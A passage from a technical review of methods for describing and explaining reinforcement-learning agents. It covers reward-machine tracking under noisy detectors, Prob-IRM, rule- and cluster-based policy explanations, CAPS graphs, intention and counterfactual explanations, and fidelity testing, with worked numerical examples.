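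The simplest method uses hard labels, where the detector labels each predicate true or false at each step and the machine moves accordingly. If the detector counts any cell with a probability of at least 0.5 as gold, one dig in the 0.6 cell moves the machine to "gold collected". The machine has no rule for going back, so every later description repeats the error.

The second method, independent belief updating, keeps a probability for every stage. Let bₜ(u) be the probability of stage u at step t, and let Mₜ(σ) be the detector's probability that σ is exactly the set of true predicates. The update is

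bₜ(u) = Σ 1[δ(u′, σ) = u] · bₜ₋₁(u′) · Mₜ(σ),

where the sum covers every previous stage u′ and every set of predicates σ. The term in square brackets is 1 if σ moves the machine from u′ to u, and 0 otherwise. So the formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways to arrive at stage u.

The third method, which the paper calls temporal dependency modelling, predicts the stage directly from the whole history of observations and actions. For example, researchers can use recorded histories labelled with the true stage to train a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network can then learn that a second dig in the same cell adds nothing.

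### Three digs in the same cell

For the gold predicate, the update simplifies to bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + (1 − bₜ₋₁)p, where p is the estimated probability that the cell contains gold. After k digs, the belief is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Digs in the 0.6 cell | Belief with independent updates | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.60 |

The formula would be right if the robot dug in three different cells, each with an independent 60% chance of gold. In a single cell, either every dig produces gold or none does. The robot learns nothing from the second and third digs, so its belief should stay at 0.6.

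After the third dig, a program that used the updated belief would report, "The robot is going to the depot because it has almost certainly collected gold." A rule that allowed only predicates that are at least 90% probable would block this claim after one or two digs but allow it after three. A more accurate description would be, "The robot has dug in one cell, which it rates as 60% likely to contain gold."

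If the policy receives the same inflated belief as an input, the right explanation of the move may still be "because its estimate of having gold had reached 94%".

The same thing can happen in the paddle game. An alarm from the contact detector was correct 28% of the time. Suppose a speck beside the paddle sets off the detector in several consecutive frames. Treating the alarms as independent would raise the probability of a contact from 28% after one alarm to 63% after three and 96% after ten, even though the same speck caused them all.

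On a small grid, the program can avoid the error by updating its belief only the first time the robot digs in each cell. This is harder with images, because two frames are rarely identical. The program would have to identify which frames are similar enough to share an error, so the paper's preferred approach is to learn these connections between frames from data.

### When later evidence should lower the belief

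The paper calls a method consistent if some ideal detector would make it give the correct probability of every stage after any history.

| Method | Detector's output | Consistent under full observation | Consistent under partial observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | one set of predicates | yes | no |
| Independent belief updating | a probability for each set of predicates | yes | no |
| Direct prediction of the stage | a probability for each stage | yes | yes |

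The gold-mining task counts as fully observable because the robot's position determines whether a dig produces gold. An ideal detector would give every cell a probability of 0 or 1, and repeated digs would then do no harm. Despite the "yes" for independent updates, repeated digs can still cause errors when the detector gives a cell a probability such as 0.6.

Under partial observation, even an ideal detector isn't enough to prevent persistent errors. In the paper's counterexample, a hidden fact is true or false with equal probability and never changes. The machine moves to a second stage if the fact is true and can't return. The first observation reveals nothing, so the belief in the second stage is correctly 0.5. The next observation shows that the fact is false, so the belief should fall to 0. Independent updating can't lower it, because the machine has no rule for leaving the second stage.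 Hard labels fail at the first observation, because they can't represent a belief of 0.5.

In the paddle game, later frames often provide evidence that an earlier detection was wrong. If the detector reports a contact but the ball keeps moving to the right, the paddle probably didn't return it. The program can withdraw the contact only if it stored its earlier measurements as well as the current stage. But it still needs the original belief to explain an earlier move.

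### What the trained agents did

The researchers tested the three methods in four environments. In Traffic Light, a car has to collect a package and return home without running a red light, but its only camera faces forwards. In Kitchen, a robot has to make sure three chores are done before it leaves a house, and can't see which ones need doing until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour is named in an instruction, then enter a portal.

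| Environment | Hard labels | Independent updates | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs in the 0.6 cell and goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same places | digs in several cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
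| Colour Matching | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The car that uses hard labels can't see the light while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, so the detector's best guess is always that the car hasn't run a red light. A description based on this guess would show no violations, however often the car ran a red light.

The kitchen robot makes the same error as in the gold-mining example, even when it does nothing. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done at the start, but the robot treats every step outside the kitchen as a new 1/3 chance that the chore is done. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, gives the robot's belief that a chore is done as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps. After ten steps, that belief is 98% for each chore and about 95% for all three together. The correct probability that all three are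 done is 1/27, or about 4%. With a 90% reporting threshold, the robot would report "All the chores are done" before it had looked inside the kitchen.

For the three environments other than gold mining, the researchers trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour per environment, or between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps, all labelled with the true predicates and stages. Over eight training runs, agents that used direct prediction learned about as fast as agents that received the true labels, and reached similar rewards. A recurrent policy without the reward machine made little progress in any environment.

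The 2022 experiments varied the size of the detector's errors in the mining task. Hard labels worked well while every cell stayed on the correct side of 0.5, but failed once a single cell crossed it. Independent updating performed poorly overall, usually because the robot dug repeatedly in one cell. When Li and colleagues corrected the updates so that repeated digs didn't count, errors harmed the robot's performance much less.

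Training led some of these agents to behave in ways, such as digging again or reversing through the junction, that caused tracking errors in addition to the random ones. A tracker's accuracy on random behaviour may therefore overstate its accuracy on the behaviour that someone wants to explain.

### High reward with a wrong description

These experiments mainly measure how much reward an agent earns, but an agent can earn a high reward while its description of the task is wrong. None of the experiments generates explanations of the agent's decisions or tests whether people understand them.

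For example, when the kitchen robot with hard labels is outside the kitchen, it assumes that all three chores still need doing, because each is more likely undone than done. The probability that all three are undone is only (2/3)³, or about 30%, but the assumption sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see which chores need doing. In Colour Matching, all three methods produced successful agents, but only direct prediction tracked the stage accurately when the car moved at random. The other methods' predictions were least certain when the car was near the distance at which it counted as touching a pillar. A trained agent could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer.

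A second test in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* is more relevant to descriptions. It measured how much probability each method gave to the true stage in 100 new episodes of random behaviour per environment. Direct prediction was the most accurate in all four environments. This supports using direct prediction to describe progress, but it does not show whether the policy bases its actions on the stage.

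In direct prediction, the network learns the stages of one particular machine, so a new task needs new training data labelled with the true stages. Some changes of stage may be too rare in the data for the network to learn. The first two methods need only predicates and can use a general model. In Traffic Light, the researchers gave GPT-4o a picture of the grid and asked for the colour of the cell that contained the agent. With GPT-4o's answers, hard labels and independent updates tracked the stage nearly as well as they did with a specially trained detector. But even if the answers about individual frames improved, the update formula would still lack information about which answers share an error.

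### Learning the machine from noisy sensors

So far, the reward machine has been correct and only the predicates have been uncertain. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns the machine itself from noisy sensor readings. An extended version, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, published in October 2026, adds neural-network policies and an environment with continuous movement.

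Prob-IRM first converts each sensor reading into a probability with Bayes' rule. In one example, an agent in an office has to fetch coffee. Two of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is one. When it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

A recorded episode then becomes a sequence of probabilities. The program samples ten true-or-false versions of the episode, making each predicate true with its estimated probability at each step. It passes them to ILASP, which learns logical rules from examples (Veronese and colleagues use this kind of rule learning to explain policies). The machine it learns should accept successful episodes, reject failed ones, and do neither for unfinished ones. ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest total of rule length and penalties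 for misclassified examples. Versions that come up more often carry larger penalties, so the machine can misclassify an unlikely one.

The agent trains on its observations and its belief about which stage the machine is in. It calculates this belief with independent updates. If the belief differs too much from how episodes end, the program learns a new machine and the agent starts training again.

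### Noise levels and results

The researchers tested three levels of sensor confidence, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where confidence is the probability that an event happened given that the sensor reported it. For something as rare as the two coffee machines, a sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time to reach 0.8. So even the sensor in the noisiest setting is far better than the contact detector in the paddle game, whose alarms had a confidence of 0.28.

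In the main tests, only the sensor for the task's first event was noisy. If the agent could fetch coffee and mail in either order, the sensors for both were noisy. The table compares Prob-IRM with a recurrent network that had no machine and with ISA, an earlier method that learns a machine but treats every sensor reading as correct.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Recurrent network | ISA |
|---|---|---|---|
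| Take coffee to the office | matches a handcrafted machine, but learns more slowly | never succeeds consistently | works only without noise |
| Take coffee and mail to the office | comparable to a handcrafted machine | fails | works only without noise |
| Visit four locations in order | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | fails | works only without noise |
| Touch red, green and blue balls in order | close to a handcrafted machine | learns much more slowly | much worse with noise |
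| Touch the same balls, with only green after red required | matches a handcrafted machine | slower, but succeeds | much worse with noise |
| Touch four colours in order | succeeds at every level | makes no progress | fails even without noise |

ISA failed in the last task because it received so many examples at once that its rule learner ran out of time, and noise had little to do with the failure.

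With a sensor confidence of 0.8, Prob-IRM agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. The rule learner needs enough episodes without sensor errors to find the right order, and each extra location makes such episodes less likely. In the main test with four locations at this noise level, learning the rules took 27% of the running time on average and 75% in the worst case.

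The researchers also compared Prob-IRM's beliefs with hard labels in the coffee task, with a sensor confidence of 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event, which left the program unable to learn a machine. So hard labels can be adequate when the designer knows the sensor's confidence.

In another test, with noise in every sensor used in the coffee task, Prob-IRM earned more reward than the handcrafted machine. Although the handcrafted machine described the task correctly, small probabilities of false coffee and office detections added up until the program sometimes ended the episode early. According to the paper, this probability built up more slowly with the learned machine. That made the learned machine better for training, but its stages don't necessarily describe the task more accurately. The handcrafted machine earned less because the method of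 updating beliefs was wrong.

### What a learned machine gets wrong

Prob-IRM's updates have the same flaw as the mining robot's. In the paper's example, the agent stays at a coffee machine and receives the same reading three times. Its belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96.

The correct belief depends on where sensor errors come from. If an error is a fixed property of the cell, such as one caused by a poster that looks like a coffee machine, repeated readings add nothing. Repeated readings are strong evidence if their errors are independent, because each one multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.01 = 99.

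| Reports of coffee in the same cell | Prob-IRM's belief | Correct if the error is fixed | Correct if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.99995 |

Prob-IRM's belief is too high in one case and too low in the other because its formula treats each reading as a new chance for coffee to appear, although all three readings are of the same cell. It also handles conflicting readings badly. If errors are independent and the second reading reports no coffee, it cancels the first and the belief should return to 2/108, or about 0.02, but Prob-IRM would leave it at 0.65.

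The paper reports that this flaw had little effect in practice. That is plausible for tasks in which an agent reaches a location and moves on, but the kitchen robot failed completely with the same kind of update. Even an agent that completes its task may have an inflated belief along the way, and a description based on that belief would include the same error.

Prob-IRM also assumes that there is no uncertainty about when an episode has ended or whether it succeeded. The paper suggests that a human supervisor could provide this information. For tasks without a clear end, the rule learner would have to handle uncertain outcomes as well as uncertain events.

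An explanation can also omit a step that the task requires. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, every episode that reaches the office also includes coffee. The simplest machine that fits these episodes has one rule, "reach the office". It classifies every recorded episode correctly, but a description based on it would leave out the coffee. To find the missing rule, the program would need examples of reaching the office without coffee, which this environment can't produce.

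## From state descriptions to explanations of decisions

A state description lists what was true when the paddle moved, but not which of those facts affected the move. In the steep-ball frame, the ball was above the paddle, approaching and descending, and its path ended below the paddle. To find out which of these four predicates matter, a program has to compare many decisions and look for what the frames with the same action have in common. If the labelling function gets a predicate wrong in some of those frames, the error carries over into the explanation.

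### Hayes and Shah's method

The method that Hayes and Shah published in 2017 works from a log of behaviour and doesn't look inside the policy. To answer the question "When do you move down?", a program takes five steps:

1. It records the state and the action at every step.
2. It finds the recorded states in which "down" dominates, meaning that the policy chose it more often than any other action.
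3. It turns each of these states into a row of true and false values, one for each predicate.
4. It looks for a short logical formula that is true of these rows and false of the rows for other actions.
5. It replaces each predicate in the formula with a prepared phrase and puts the phrases into a template, such as "I [action] when [condition]".

The method also answers two more kinds of question. To answer "Why didn't you move up?", the program compares the current state with similar states in which the policy does move up, and reports the difference. With the steep ball, the answer might be, "I didn't move up because the ball's path ends below the paddle. I move up when it does not." To answer "What will you do when the ball is above the paddle?", the program selects the states that match the condition and describes those in which the policy takes each action: "I move down when the path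 ends below the paddle, and up when it does not."

Hayes and Shah's three case studies each use a different kind of controller: handwritten conditional logic for a robot that inspects parts, a table of learned values for a robot that delivers parts across a grid, and a deep neural network that balances the pole in CartPole. The method applies to all three because it needs only states and actions. Its answers can help people find faults. A co-worker who asks why the inspection robot skipped a part might learn that the robot hadn't detected the part, and would then check the camera before the control program.

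This method doesn't fully answer "why" questions. *Bridging the Gap* notes that Hayes and Shah describe the states in which a policy selects an action, but don't try to explain why it selects that action. The answer about the steep ball gives a difference between two groups of states, but leaves out that moving up would have missed the ball.

### Minimising the formula

Suppose the paddle game's log has 200 frames and the vocabulary has three predicates: whether the ball's path ends below the paddle, whether the paddle is at the bottom edge of the screen, and whether the ball is above the paddle.

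| Path ends below | Paddle at bottom edge | Ball above | Frames | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 50 | down |
| true | false | false | 30 | down |
| true | true | true | 0 | not seen |
| true | true | false | 0 | not seen |
| false | false | true | 40 | up |
| false | false | false | 50 | up |
| false | true | true | 20 | up |
| false | true | false | 10 | up |

Two combinations are missing because a paddle at the bottom edge leaves only a few pixels below its centre where a path could end.

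Hayes and Shah shorten the formula with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which repeatedly merges rows that differ in only one predicate and drops that predicate. The two "down" rows differ only in whether the ball is above the paddle, so they merge into "the path ends below the paddle and the paddle is not at the bottom edge".

The next step depends on how the program treats the two missing combinations. If it may cover them freely, it merges them into "the path ends below the paddle and the paddle is at the bottom edge". This condition differs from the previous one only in the bottom edge, so the program merges again and drops that predicate too. With p for "path ends below", e for "at the bottom edge" and a for "ball above", the calculation is

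(p ∧ ¬e ∧ a) ∨ (p ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬a) = p ∧ ¬e, and (p ∧ ¬e) ∨ (p ∧ e) = p,

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The answer is then "I move down when the path ends below the paddle". If the program has to exclude combinations it has never seen, it stops at p ∧ ¬e, and the answer gains the words "and the paddle is not at the bottom edge".

Real logs usually produce several merged conditions. The algorithm then picks the smallest set of conditions that covers every selected row and joins them with "or".

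### Claiming too much or too little

Both answers fit all 200 frames, but the shorter one also covers the two unobserved combinations. It predicts that the policy would move down at the bottom edge, where the paddle can't go any lower. The policy might do anything there, since it rarely or never encountered that position in training.

An explanation overstates when it covers states in which the policy does something else, and understates when it leaves out states in which the policy takes the action being explained. Suppose someone starts the game from the missing positions and records 20 more frames. If the policy keeps the paddle still in all of them, the shorter answer covers 100 frames and is wrong in 20, an overstatement of 20%. If the policy moves down in all of them, the longer answer misses 20 of the 100 "down" frames, an understatement of 20%. Both rates are zero for both answers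 in the original log, so neither rate could have shown which answer was better.

Even ten predicates have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 200 frames can contain at most 200 of them, so at least 80% are missing. A formula that is allowed to cover any missing combination may be short mainly because there is so little evidence to contradict it. A program could keep the short answer and state its limit: "I move down when the path ends below the paddle. My records don't include this situation at the bottom edge."

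### Too many predicates, or too few

The minimisation needs much more computation as the vocabulary grows. A condition can require a predicate to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n predicates give 3ⁿ possible conditions. That is 27 for three predicates, 59,049 for ten and about 3.5 billion for 20. Terra and colleagues give the algorithm's complexity as 3ⁿ/n, which is about 174 million for 20 predicates.

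A small vocabulary causes a different problem. If "down" occurs at least once with each of the eight combinations in the paddle game, the merging continues until no predicates are left. The formula is then true in every state, so the program has no condition to report.

A few unusual moves can cause this. When positions are continuous, almost every exact state occurs only once in the log, so the action the policy took there is automatically the dominant one. A single random move down then adds its row to the "down" rows, as does a frame in which the detector got a predicate wrong.

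The program also minimises the formula for each action separately, so the same condition can appear in two answers. For example, with the original four predicates, "When do you move down?" and "When do you move up?" would get the same answer for the steep and shallow balls.

### Summarising clusters of states

Terra and colleagues replaced the minimisation with a method that clusters similar states and describes what is typical of each cluster. A language model first turns the user's question into a database query that retrieves the relevant states, such as all those in which the agent moved down. The program then converts these states into rows of predicate values and clusters the rows with the standard K-means algorithm.

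Within each cluster, the program counts how often each row occurs. It keeps the most common rows until they make up a chosen share of the cluster, and discards the rest. A predicate enters the cluster's condition only if it has the same value in all the remaining rows. The program then joins the clusters' conditions with "or".

Suppose one cluster contains 100 frames in which the paddle moved down. In 70 of them, the path ends below the paddle and the ball is above the paddle. In 25, the path ends below the paddle but the ball is not above it. In the other five, the ball is above the paddle but the path doesn't end below it. The paddle is never at the bottom edge.

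| Share of the cluster to keep | Frames kept | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | the path ends below the paddle, the ball is above it, and it is not at the bottom edge |
| 90% | 95 | the path ends below the paddle, and it is not at the bottom edge |
| 100% | 100 | the paddle is not at the bottom edge |

Keeping 70% makes the condition too narrow, because it then requires the ball to be above the paddle. If everything is kept, five unusual frames remove the one predicate that matters. Formula minimisation has no such setting. If it had to exclude missing combinations, it would describe these 100 frames as "the path ends below the paddle or the ball is above it, and the paddle is not at the bottom edge". The five frames would add a second condition that looks as important as the first.

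Terra and colleagues tested shares from 10% to 100%. Averaged over their environments, F1 was highest (54.4) at a share of 70%. Raising the share to 100% increased the proportion of logged states that matched some condition from 96.3% to 100%, but F1 dropped to 42.6.

When a condition appears under several actions, the rules used to test fidelity can predict only one of them. The best of four formulas for weighting the actions took the frames where the condition held and used the share in which the policy chose each action. Its accuracy was 68.3%. Another formula, with 60.3% accuracy, used the share of each action's frames in which the condition held, which favours rare actions. Suppose a condition holds in 60 of 600 "down" frames and 40 of 50 "up" frames. The policy moves down more often under this condition, but the second formula gives "down" a weight of 0.1 and "up" a weight of 0.8.

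The comparison with Hayes and Shah's method used two levels per feature, because the older method accepts only true-or-false predicates.

| Environment | Conditions, older method | Conditions, clustering | F1 (%), older method | F1 (%), clustering | Uncovered states (%), older method | Uncovered states (%), clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | no explanation | 13.6 | – | 72.3 | – | 1.7 |
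| MountainCar | no explanation | 7.6 | – | 54.0 | – | 1.5 |
| LunarLander | 56.9 | 24.4 | 35.1 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Antenna tilt | 16.8 | 17.9 | 60.2 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

The older method produced nothing for CartPole and MountainCar because every combination of predicates occurred. This is easy to believe with such long logs, since MountainCar's two features allow only four combinations and CartPole has 16.

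When the older method did produce an explanation, it predicted the agent's actions better than the rules from clustering. In LunarLander, however, it needed more than twice as many conditions. The rules from clustering also earned more reward when they controlled the spacecraft, though both sets of rules scored below zero.

These averages are somewhat unfair to clustering because they include its poor settings, such as keeping 10% or 100% of each cluster. A closer comparison is the antenna test with median thresholds and 70% of each cluster kept, where Terra and colleagues also adjusted the thresholds to reduce duplicates. Clustering had an F1 of 59.3 in that test, against 60.2 for the older method, and its rules earned about 3% more reward. Clustering can also use more than two levels per feature, which raised fidelity considerably in their other tests.

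Clustering has the advantage of always returning an explanation, but when the older method returns nothing, the user at least learns that the vocabulary doesn't separate the actions cleanly. Clustering describes the typical cases just as fluently whether exceptions are rare or common, so users need to see the fidelity next to the explanation.

### Other questions need other forms

Both methods describe the conditions under which a policy takes an action. Other explanations cover what happens after the action, what it contributes to, or what would be wrong with an alternative.

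| Form of explanation | Typical question | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned logic rules | When do you slow down for another car? | a log of states and actions |
| Summary graph | What do you usually do over a whole game? | a log, and the agent's estimates of future reward |
| Policy graph with intentions | What is this action for? | a log, and a list of possible goals |
| Missing precondition or action cost | Why not follow my plan instead? | a simulator in which to try the plan |
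| Task-order diagram | When do these two robots do this job together? | a record of the tasks each robot completed |

### Rules with variables

Rows of true-or-false values become awkward when a scene contains many similar objects. Veronese and colleagues explain the decisions of a simulated car that has to cross a road intersection by slowing down, speeding up or keeping its speed. For each of up to 15 vehicles, three predicates state whether it is crossing, whether it is in the car's lane, and whether it is directly in front. Together with "the car itself is crossing", this makes 46 true-or-false values before any distances are included, which would allow about 9 × 10²¹ possible conditions.

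A logic rule can use a variable instead of naming each vehicle. For example, "slow down if some vehicle is crossing and is closer than 20" covers all 15 vehicles. Veronese and colleagues learn such rules with ILASP, the program that Prob-IRM uses to learn reward machines. Each logged decision becomes an example for which the rules must produce the action the agent took and no other. ILASP can also choose the number in a rule, such as the distance of 20, and it searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

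The rules learned for the trained car depended mainly on its distance to other vehicles crossing the intersection. The car sped up only when no other vehicle was in the way.

Preferring short rules has the same effect as covering missing combinations freely. In the log of 200 frames, "down if the path ends below the paddle" fits every example, so ILASP would not need to add a condition about the bottom edge. The rule would again cover positions that the log doesn't contain.

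### Summary graphs

Rules treat each decision separately, but some strategies make sense only as a sequence. In MountainCar, the car has to go up the left slope first to build up enough speed to climb the hill on the right. Moving left looks like a mistake to anyone who sees only that step.

*CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) summarises a policy as a graph. Each node is a group of similar states, and arrows show which action the agent takes from a group, where it ends up and how often. In the MountainCar graph, the car alternates between actions at the bottom of the valley, climbs the left slope, and then usually coasts down fast enough to reach the goal.

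The program starts with at most 500 logged steps. It groups them by the original measurements, the action taken, and the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. The grouping algorithm builds a tree, and cutting the tree at a greater height or depth gives fewer or more groups. The program chooses the cut that minimises

value error + average uncertainty about the action + α × number of groups.

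The value error measures how badly the graph's transitions reproduce the agent's estimates of future reward. The constant α sets the penalty for a large graph, so raising α produces a simpler but less accurate graph.

The program labels the groups with predicates only after that. A poor vocabulary therefore can't spoil the graph, though it can leave two different groups with the same label.

McCalmone and colleagues found that Hayes and Shah's approach often produced no label for a group, because it requires a predicate to have the same value in every state in the group. *CAPS* requires a predicate to be true in only a chosen share of those states. For one CartPole group, the older approach gave no explanation, while *CAPS* described the pole as standing up, the cart as moving left or right, and the cart as on the left or in the middle. "Moving left or right" conveys little more than that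 the cart is moving. For another group, the older label was "Cart is moving left", and *CAPS* added the cart's position and the state of the pole.

The rule for choosing between "and" and "or" prevents some false claims. The user marks predicates that can't be true together, such as "moving left" and "moving right", and the program joins these with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" only if they are strongly correlated. If two predicates are each true in 60% of a group but both true in only 20%, their correlation is about −0.67, so the label correctly uses "or".

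But two statements can be uncorrelated even when they are usually true together. If each is true in 95% of frames, independently of the other, both are true in about 90%, yet their correlation is zero. The published rule would therefore join them with "or", making the label vaguer than necessary.

In a test with about 2,000 steps in each of five environments, the *CAPS* graphs predicted the agent's actions about as well as two earlier kinds of policy graph, or better, in four of the five. The exception was a simple grid task, where one of the earlier methods could nearly memorise the action for each state. The test checked only single actions, so it doesn't show whether the graphs get longer sequences right. For example, if a group contains balls moving at both steep and shallow angles, following the arrows from one group to the next can join the start of one ball's path to the end of another's.

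### What an action is for

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that people usually explain deliberate actions by their purpose. A cook would say they put a pot of water on the stove to make pasta, and probably not because the pot was full and the stove was free. The explanation "I move down when the path ends below the paddle" leaves out the purpose of moving down, which is to return the ball.

To give answers of this kind, their program needs a list of possible goals, which they call desires. A person defines each goal as a set of states and an action to take in them, such as delivering soup when the cook is holding soup and facing the counter. For any other state, the program uses the policy graph to calculate the probability that the agent will reach the goal. If this probability exceeds a threshold set by the user, the program attributes the corresponding intention to the agent. "Intention"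 here means only that the recorded behaviour usually leads to the goal.

In the paddle game, the goal of returning the ball could be "stay still when the ball is near and level with the paddle". Suppose the log shows that the policy moves down for 90% of steep balls and stays still for the rest. After moving down, the paddle gets level with the ball 80% of the time, and the policy then stays still in 95% of cases. After staying still at the start, it always misses. The intention value before the move is

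0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68.

With a limit of 0.5, the program would answer "What do you intend to do?" with "return the ball", but with a limit of 0.7 it would report no intention. A higher limit makes the answers more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

To answer "Why are you moving down?", the program compares the intention value before the move with the chance of success after it, which is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The move raises the intention value by about 0.08. This increase is small, even though staying still would lower the value to 0, because the value before the move already assumes that the policy will probably move down. The more consistently an agent makes a good move, the smaller the improvement the program reports for it.

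The same effect may explain an odd answer in one of the paper's Overcooked examples. A cook is holding a dish next to a pot of finished soup, and the value for delivering soup is 0.82. The program's answer to why the cook picks up the soup is that doing so has a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. Its answer to "How?" is more useful. The program follows the steps that lead to the highest values: pick up the soup, go right, go down and hand it over. This shows only the most promising route, so the program can also sample ordinary routes, including ones that fail.

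The goals are guesses and may not match the log. In one kitchen, an agent trained to work with a human-like partner never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the three proposed goals, so the program couldn't explain its behaviour. But a high value doesn't confirm that the agent pursues a goal. A Pong policy that follows the opponent's paddle also returns the ball, so the program would assign it the same intention.

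A log is also poorly suited to answering "Why didn't you do something else?" If the policy almost never moves up for a steep ball, the log contains too few examples to estimate what would happen if it did. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that answering such questions requires a causal model of the environment as well as statistics about past behaviour.

### Why not follow another plan

*Bridging the Gap* avoids this problem by running the user's proposed plan in a simulator to check whether it fails or only has a higher cost than the agent's own. If the plan fails, the explanation names a missing precondition of the first action that fails, as with the skull in Montezuma's Revenge.

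If the user's alternative plan works but has a higher total cost, the explanation gives the minimum cost of one or more of its actions. In a modified version of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent reaches a key by jumping over a skull, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why it doesn't attack the skull instead. The answer is that attacking costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left.

The paper defines this minimum as

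C({c₁, …, cₖ}, a) = the lowest cost of action a in any state where c₁, …, cₖ are all true.

The program adds up the minimum costs of the user's actions. If the sum exceeds the cost of the agent's plan, the program has shown that the user's plan is worse, without listing every detail of the costs. The paper tests this on a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which pushing a box from a pink cell costs 10 instead of 1. Suppose the agent's plan costs 20, and the user's plan has 12 actions, one of which is a push from a pink cell. The user's plan costs at least 11 × 1 + 10 = 21, which is more than 20, so the explanation only has to mention the pink cell.

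To keep explanations short, the program first tries to describe each action's cost with one predicate, then allows two, and so on. It estimates the minimum costs by sampling states near those in the two plans. If it samples too few, it may miss the states where an action's cost is lowest and overestimate the minimum, which can make the user's plan look worse than it is.

The program found the correct precondition or cost in every test, but there were few tests, and all of them used deterministic games. The researchers also produced the failing or costlier plans themselves by playing the games.

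The method assumes that the agent chooses well according to its own model of the task, which a trained policy may not do. If the policy moves up for a steep ball and misses, a user who proposes moving down has the better plan, and neither kind of explanation applies. The paper suggests that the system could then adopt the user's plan. This would correct the mistake but wouldn't explain to the user why the policy made it.

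### Several agents without a shared clock

Explanations become less certain when several robots act independently and see only what is near them. One robot's log doesn't record what the others were doing, and without a common clock, the order of two tasks may be unknown. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) extend Hayes and Shah's approach to this situation.

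Their program turns the logs from one episode into a diagram of tasks, where an arrow from A to C means A came before C. Suppose robots 2 and 4 do task C together, robot 2 has already done task A, and robot 1 does task B somewhere else. The diagram has an arrow from A to C but no path between B and C, so the order of B and C is unknown.

To answer "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?", the program collects diagrams from many episodes. It turns the tasks into true-or-false values, treats tasks of unknown order as true, and minimises the formula with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm. The template then uses "must" for definite conditions and "may" for uncertain ones, so an answer might state that task A must be completed and task B may need to be completed. The program uses the same diagrams to answer "Why not?" questions by looking for what is missing, and "What do they do next?" by listing the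 tasks that definitely follow and those that might.

The minimisation is still exponential, so a person who knows the task first selects the relevant predicates. Boggess and colleagues applied the method to problems with up to nine agents and 19 tasks. On the largest problem in each of four environments, their diagrams had 7 to 20 nodes, while a version of *CAPS* with a separate graph for each agent had 265 to 1,274. Part of this gap arises because each diagram describes one episode, while the *CAPS* graphs combine 100.

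Both "must" and "may" can mislead. "Task A must be completed" means that the robots did A before C in the episodes where they did C, but this order could be a habit of these robots rather than a requirement of the task. "Task B may need to be completed" can simply mean that nobody knows when B happened, even if B has nothing to do with C.

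## Testing whether the agent uses what the description says

A log records which predicates were true and which action followed, but not whether the policy used any of those predicates. The description "I move down when the ball's path ends below the paddle" can be true and predict the paddle's moves well even if nothing in the policy depends on the ball. Hayes and Shah state that their predicates need not exist in the robot's code or depend on its sensors. People write the predicates to describe a situation to other people, and the robot may choose its actions on some other basis.

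In the paddle game, a rule about the ball and a rule about the opponent predict different moves at only three heights of the agent's paddle. If the paddle were equally likely to be at any of 150 heights, the two rules would differ in 2% of frames. The rule about the ball would then have a fidelity of 98% even if the agent's policy followed the opponent instead.

Checking predictions on new data is the easiest but weakest test. Reading the predicate from the network's internal activity gives stronger evidence because it shows that the network contains the information. To find out whether the agent's action depends on that information, researchers have to change the information and see what the agent does.

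### Predicting actions in new games

An explanation should predict the agent's actions in games that were not used to build it. The data has to be split by whole games, because adjacent frames are nearly identical, and a rule that fits one frame by accident will usually fit the next.

Fidelity should also be compared with a baseline. In the log of 200 frames used to derive the rule about the ball's path, the policy moved up in 120, so the rule "always move up" has a fidelity of 60%. A fidelity of 85% measured on 200 new frames has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 2.5 percentage points. This understates the uncertainty because frames from the same rally are not independent.

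Comparing the rule with a competing rule is more informative. In 1,000 new frames, the rule about the ball and the rule about the opponent would disagree in about 20. If the policy follows the opponent, the opponent rule will be right in all 20 and the ball rule in none, even though their overall fidelities are close, at 100% and 98%. New data can therefore separate the two explanations, but only if someone has thought of the competing rule.

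Veronese and colleagues calculate agreement separately for each action. Their activation rate for an action a is

(steps in which the agent took a and the rules also produce a) / (steps in which the agent took a).

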